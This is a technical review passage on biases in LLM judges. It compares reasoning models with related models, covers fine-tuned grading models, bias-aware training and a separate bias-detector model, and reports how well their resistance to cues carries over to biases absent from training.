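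### Reasoning models and their closest relatives

To see what reasoning training does, researchers need to compare models that have had it with similar models that haven't. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Llama 3.3 70B with a version of it that learned to reason from R1.

On four sets of ranked answer pairs, Wang and colleagues told each judge that most people preferred the worse answer. This lowered V3's accuracy by an average of 32.5 percentage points and R1's by 20.5. The original Llama lost 36.5 points and its reasoning version 27.8. Both reasoning models thus lost less accuracy than their counterparts, although Wang and colleagues describe reasoning models as more vulnerable to this bias. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, lost only 7 points, so something else in its training reduced the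 bias much more than reasoning did in the other models.

The two pairs give opposite results on multiple-choice exam questions, which test the model's own answers rather than its grading. When an invented authority supported a wrong option, R1 kept its choice on 80% of questions and V3 on 55%. The reasoning version of Llama kept its choice on only 39%, and the original on 55%. However, the reasoning version's results are unstable. Its accuracy on mathematics questions without any cue was 37% in one experiment and 57% in another.

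Zhou and colleagues also credit reasoning for the low bias sensitivity of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini on JudgeBiasBench. But Kimi K2, which answers without long reasoning, had nearly the same overall score as o4-mini. It was less biased by length than R1 and o4-mini, but more biased by false majorities and answer order. Reasoning may therefore help with some cues and not others, but these models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

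### "Wait, let me think"

Wang and colleagues noticed that R1 tended to favour the later answer. On one set of pairs, it was right 85% of the time when the better answer came last and 60% when it came first. They suspected that R1 treated the later answer as a more considered conclusion. To test this, they inserted the "wait, wait, wait" phrase that JudgeBiasBench later adopted, and the preference for the later answer grew. They call this superficial reflection bias.

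Reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, because V3 had a much stronger preference for the later answer (93% against 39% on the same pairs). Wang and colleagues suggest that the two DeepSeek models share training data that favours final conclusions. The two Llama models fit the reasoning-training explanation better. On the same answer pairs, the original model favoured the first answer and the reasoning version favoured the last, but the other sets don't show as clear a reversal.

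In Zhou and colleagues' test, the same phrase affected models both with and without reasoning training. It overturned 11.4% of R1's correct verdicts, 8.5% of o4-mini's and 8.7% of Kimi K2's. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without reasoning training, was by far the most affected, losing 33.7%. A model can apparently learn from ordinary text to treat "wait" as the start of a correction.

### Models fine-tuned to grade

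Developers have trained small open models as cheap substitutes for commercial judges since at least 2023, when JudgeLM appeared. Zhou and colleagues tested JudgeLM and three other such models. The table also includes Llama-3.1-8B, the base model for Selene. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 31.6 | 53.4 |
| Auto-J-13B | 38.5 | 65.6 |
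| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 42.4 | 66.1 |
| Selene-1-Mini (8B) | 23.9 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6 | 71.2 |

JudgeLM was barely more accurate than chance. Prometheus was right more often, but a confident tone overturned 68% of its correct verdicts, and adding details such as numbers overturned 69%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may encourage judges to rely on superficial features. The age of the underlying models could also explain the poor results. In the comparison between Selene and Llama, which avoids that problem, the fine-tuned judge was less biased.

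A larger pair of models gave mixed results. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* compared Llama-3.1-70B with a judge that the company Skywork had made from it. Skywork's judge was only slightly more accurate than Llama when the worse answer was longer or was falsely said to have majority support. It was much less accurate when the wrong answers had a cheerful tone, at 61% against Llama's 86%. That test offers three or four options, though, and the format may have been unfamiliar to a judge trained on pairs of answers.

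Newer specialised judges can also be more biased than the models they come from. One kind, the typed decision model, returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text, which makes it very cheap to run. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight of these models in October 2026, along with five LLM judges from 2026 and two older ones. They subtracted the verdicts that changed when they sent the same prompt twice, so that random variation wouldn't count as bias.

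A false majority changed 6 in 100 of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts. It changed 26 in 100 for Perplexity Decider and 27 in 100 for Clef, two decision models fine-tuned from Qwen3.8-27B. All eight decision models were also biased by position, while the 2026 LLM judges hardly were. Lukassen and colleagues can't say whether fine-tuning caused these differences, because the LLM judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict and the decision models could not. Asking Qwen3.8-27B for a verdict without an explanation would help to separate the two possible causes.

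### Training against misleading answers

OffsetBias (2024) tried to make judges more robust by adding training examples in which the rejected answer looked good but contained serious errors. Zhou and colleagues went further and built rejected answers around the specific biases in their benchmark.

The researchers started from ordinary preference data. For biases involving features such as length or confident tone, GPT-4o wrote extra rejected answers that displayed the feature prominently and contained subtle errors. In one example, the user asks "What's 2 plus 2 but spooky". The chosen answer is 4, in a spooky voice, while the new rejected answer says the result is "undoubtedly" 666. GPT-4o then checked whether the chosen answer was still better, and the researchers dropped the 11.9% of new answers that failed this check.

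A judge that writes out its verdicts is first trained to imitate a small number of GPT-4o's explanations, then trained by reinforcement learning. It writes four judgements of the same pair and gets a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one, with 0.5 deducted for a broken format. Training raises the probability of the judgements that score above the average of the four. Favouring an answer because it says "undoubtedly" earns no reward, because in these pairs the confident answer is the wrong one.

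A judge that outputs scores learns by contrast. Its loss compares the chosen answer with all the rejected ones at once:

loss = −log [exp(s⁺ ÷ τ) ÷ (exp(s⁺ ÷ τ) + exp(s⁻ ÷ τ) + Σ exp(s̃ᵢ ÷ τ))]

Here s⁺ is the score of the chosen answer, s⁻ is the score of the original rejected answer, and the s̃ᵢ are the scores of the rejected answers with cues. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 0.5, controls how much the differences between scores affect the loss. Without the last term and with τ equal to 1, the formula is the reward-model loss used in RLHF.

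Suppose the chosen answer scores 2 and the original rejected answer scores 1. The loss is about 0.13, which leaves little to correct. If a rejected answer with a confident tone scores 1.8, the loss rises to about 0.59, and training mostly pushes the model to lower that score.

The table compares this method with training on ordinary preference data and on OffsetBias data. All figures are percentages.

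| Judge | Training data | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, writes verdicts | None | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 |
| | Ordinary | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 |
| | OffsetBias | 20.5 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| | Bias-aware | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, outputs scores | Ordinary | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 |
| | OffsetBias | 29.6 | 77.4 | 60.9 |
| | Bias-aware | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 |
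| Llama-3.1-8B, outputs scores | Ordinary | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 |
| | OffsetBias | 27.7 | 78.4 | 63.5 |
| | Bias-aware | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 |

Bias-aware training cut sensitivity by about half or more compared with ordinary training. For the judge that writes verdicts, most of the reduction came from reinforcement learning, which alone lowered sensitivity from 26.9% to 12.7%. Imitating GPT-4o's explanations alone lowered it only to 26.4%.

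The loss in general accuracy was small. On four other benchmarks, the judge that writes verdicts scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than after ordinary training, but still higher than before any training. The judges that output scores lost 2.6 and 4.0 points on JudgeBench and improved slightly on the other three. The researchers used one biased pair for every four ordinary ones. When they used equal numbers, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 60.7% to 53.2% and sensitivity did not improve.

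Zhou and colleagues report results without bias-aware training only for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the gain holds at other sizes.

### When the cue always marks the wrong answer

After bias-aware training, all three judges were more accurate with the cues than without them. A judge that ignored the cues would be about equally accurate in both cases. These judges may have learned to mark down any answer with a cue, which raises accuracy on JudgeBiasBench because the cue nearly always favours the worse answer, as it did in training.

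Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this risk with two-option exam questions. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on prompts that included a claim that most people chose a certain option. When the claim was always false in training, the model learned to resist false claims, and the share of choices it kept rose from 63.6% to 84.2%. But when the claim supported the right option, that share fell from 90.4% to 71.2%, because the model had learned to oppose the majority.

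They avoided this by making the claim true in half of the training prompts, so neither following nor opposing it brought any reward on average. The model then kept 80.0% of its choices when the claim was false and 89.7% when it was true. It also beat larger models without this training, answering 83.3% of questions correctly with a false claim in the prompt, compared with 75.2% for Qwen3-14B.

Judges can come to distrust certain cues without this kind of training. In the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, R1's accuracy on one set of pairs rose from 68% to 81% when an authority endorsed the worse answer. The researchers suggest that the endorsement prompted closer checking. Lukassen and colleagues put invented citations on either answer, and their results suggest a simpler explanation. The typical decision model avoided the cited answer whether it was better or worse, so its accuracy rose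 from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. All five LLM judges from 2026 also favored better answers less when those answers were padded. A test that padded only the worse answers would miss this bias.

### A separate bias detector

Outsiders can't freely retrain a company's commercial judge, so Yang and colleagues left the judge unchanged and trained a second model to detect bias in its verdicts. This detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict, writes out its reasoning, and decides whether the verdict is biased. If it is, the judge receives this reasoning and decides again. The cycle repeats until the detector finds no bias or the number of rounds reaches a fixed limit.

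The researchers trained detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 1,670 explanations from a larger reasoning model. They covered four biases: length, position, bandwagon and emotional tone. The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter detector affected three Llama 3.1 judges. The first three columns give the percentage accuracy with the cue present, and the last gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly in both orders.

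| Judge | Length | Bandwagon | Emotional tone | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 20.2 → 92.0 | 34.6 → 54.0 | 64.4 → 86.6 | 34.6 → 43.4 |
| Llama 70B | 56.2 → 94.0 | 65.6 → 71.0 | 86.1 → 90.0 | 53.4 → 61.4 |
| Llama 405B | 61.9 → 93.7 | 66.3 → 71.9 | 87.4 → 89.9 | 55.8 → 66.4 |

The smallest judge improved most on every bias except position, but it also had the most room to improve. Larger judges such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 more often kept their verdict after a warning, which Yang and colleagues attribute to greater confidence.

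In the length test, all three judges ended at nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that the detector mostly determined the final verdict. Each pair in the test sets a bare correct number against a long wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. Llama 8B judged 92% of these pairs correctly with the detector's help, but it judged only 44% correctly both with that help and in the original version, where the correct answer was a full solution. So on 48% of the pairs, the help corrected a verdict that had been wrong even without the length cue. The detector was probably solving the problems for Llama 8B, which fixes judgement errors as well as bias.

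Yang and colleagues tested whether the detector had just learned to prefer short answers by building a set in which the longer answer was always right. The detector still worked, but a version trained only to label verdicts as biased or unbiased, without reasoning, got every case wrong.

The gains were much smaller on other benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter detector raised average accuracy across eight judges by only one to two points on LLMBar and JudgeBench, while the 14-billion-parameter version raised it by about 5 to 11 points.

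### Biases absent from training

Neither bias-aware training nor the detector was tested on biases missing from its training data. The OffsetBias results hint at how training might carry over to such biases, because that data targets attractive wrong answers in general, not the twelve cues in JudgeBiasBench. Training on OffsetBias lowered the sensitivity of judges that output scores by less than four points, while training on the twelve cues lowered it by more than twenty. For judges that write verdicts, OffsetBias did no better than ordinary preference data, though the researchers trained the OffsetBias version by imitation instead of reinforcement.

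Wang and colleagues (2026) test directly whether training on one cue carries over to others, because their model trained only on claims about the majority. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B kept its choice when a cue worked against the correct option. In the position test, the correct option came second.

| Cue | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False majority (in training) | 63.6% | 80.0% |
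| Irrelevant remark | 40.6% | 79.7% |
| Invented authority | 68.5% | 72.9% |
| Position | 38.6% | 36.4% |

The large gain in resistance to irrelevant remarks may be partly an error. The untrained model's results with these remarks are almost identical on two different sets of questions, possibly because someone copied one row into both tables. On two other benchmarks, the untrained model already kept more than 90% of its choices despite such remarks, so training could add little.

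The gain for authority is better supported. It was 6.7 points on medical questions and 18.5 on a test of everyday reasoning, and the same training made Llama-3.2-3B more resistant to both authority claims and irrelevant remarks. Position bias is different because the prompt contains no sentence that the model could learn to discount. After training, the model handled position better in subjects it had trained on, but not in new ones.

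These are multiple-choice questions, so the same training might work less well when a judge compares free-form answers. A judge that outputs probabilities doesn't need such training to correct position bias. Lukassen and colleagues recommend asking it in both orders and averaging the results, which cancels any preference for a position but takes twice the compute.
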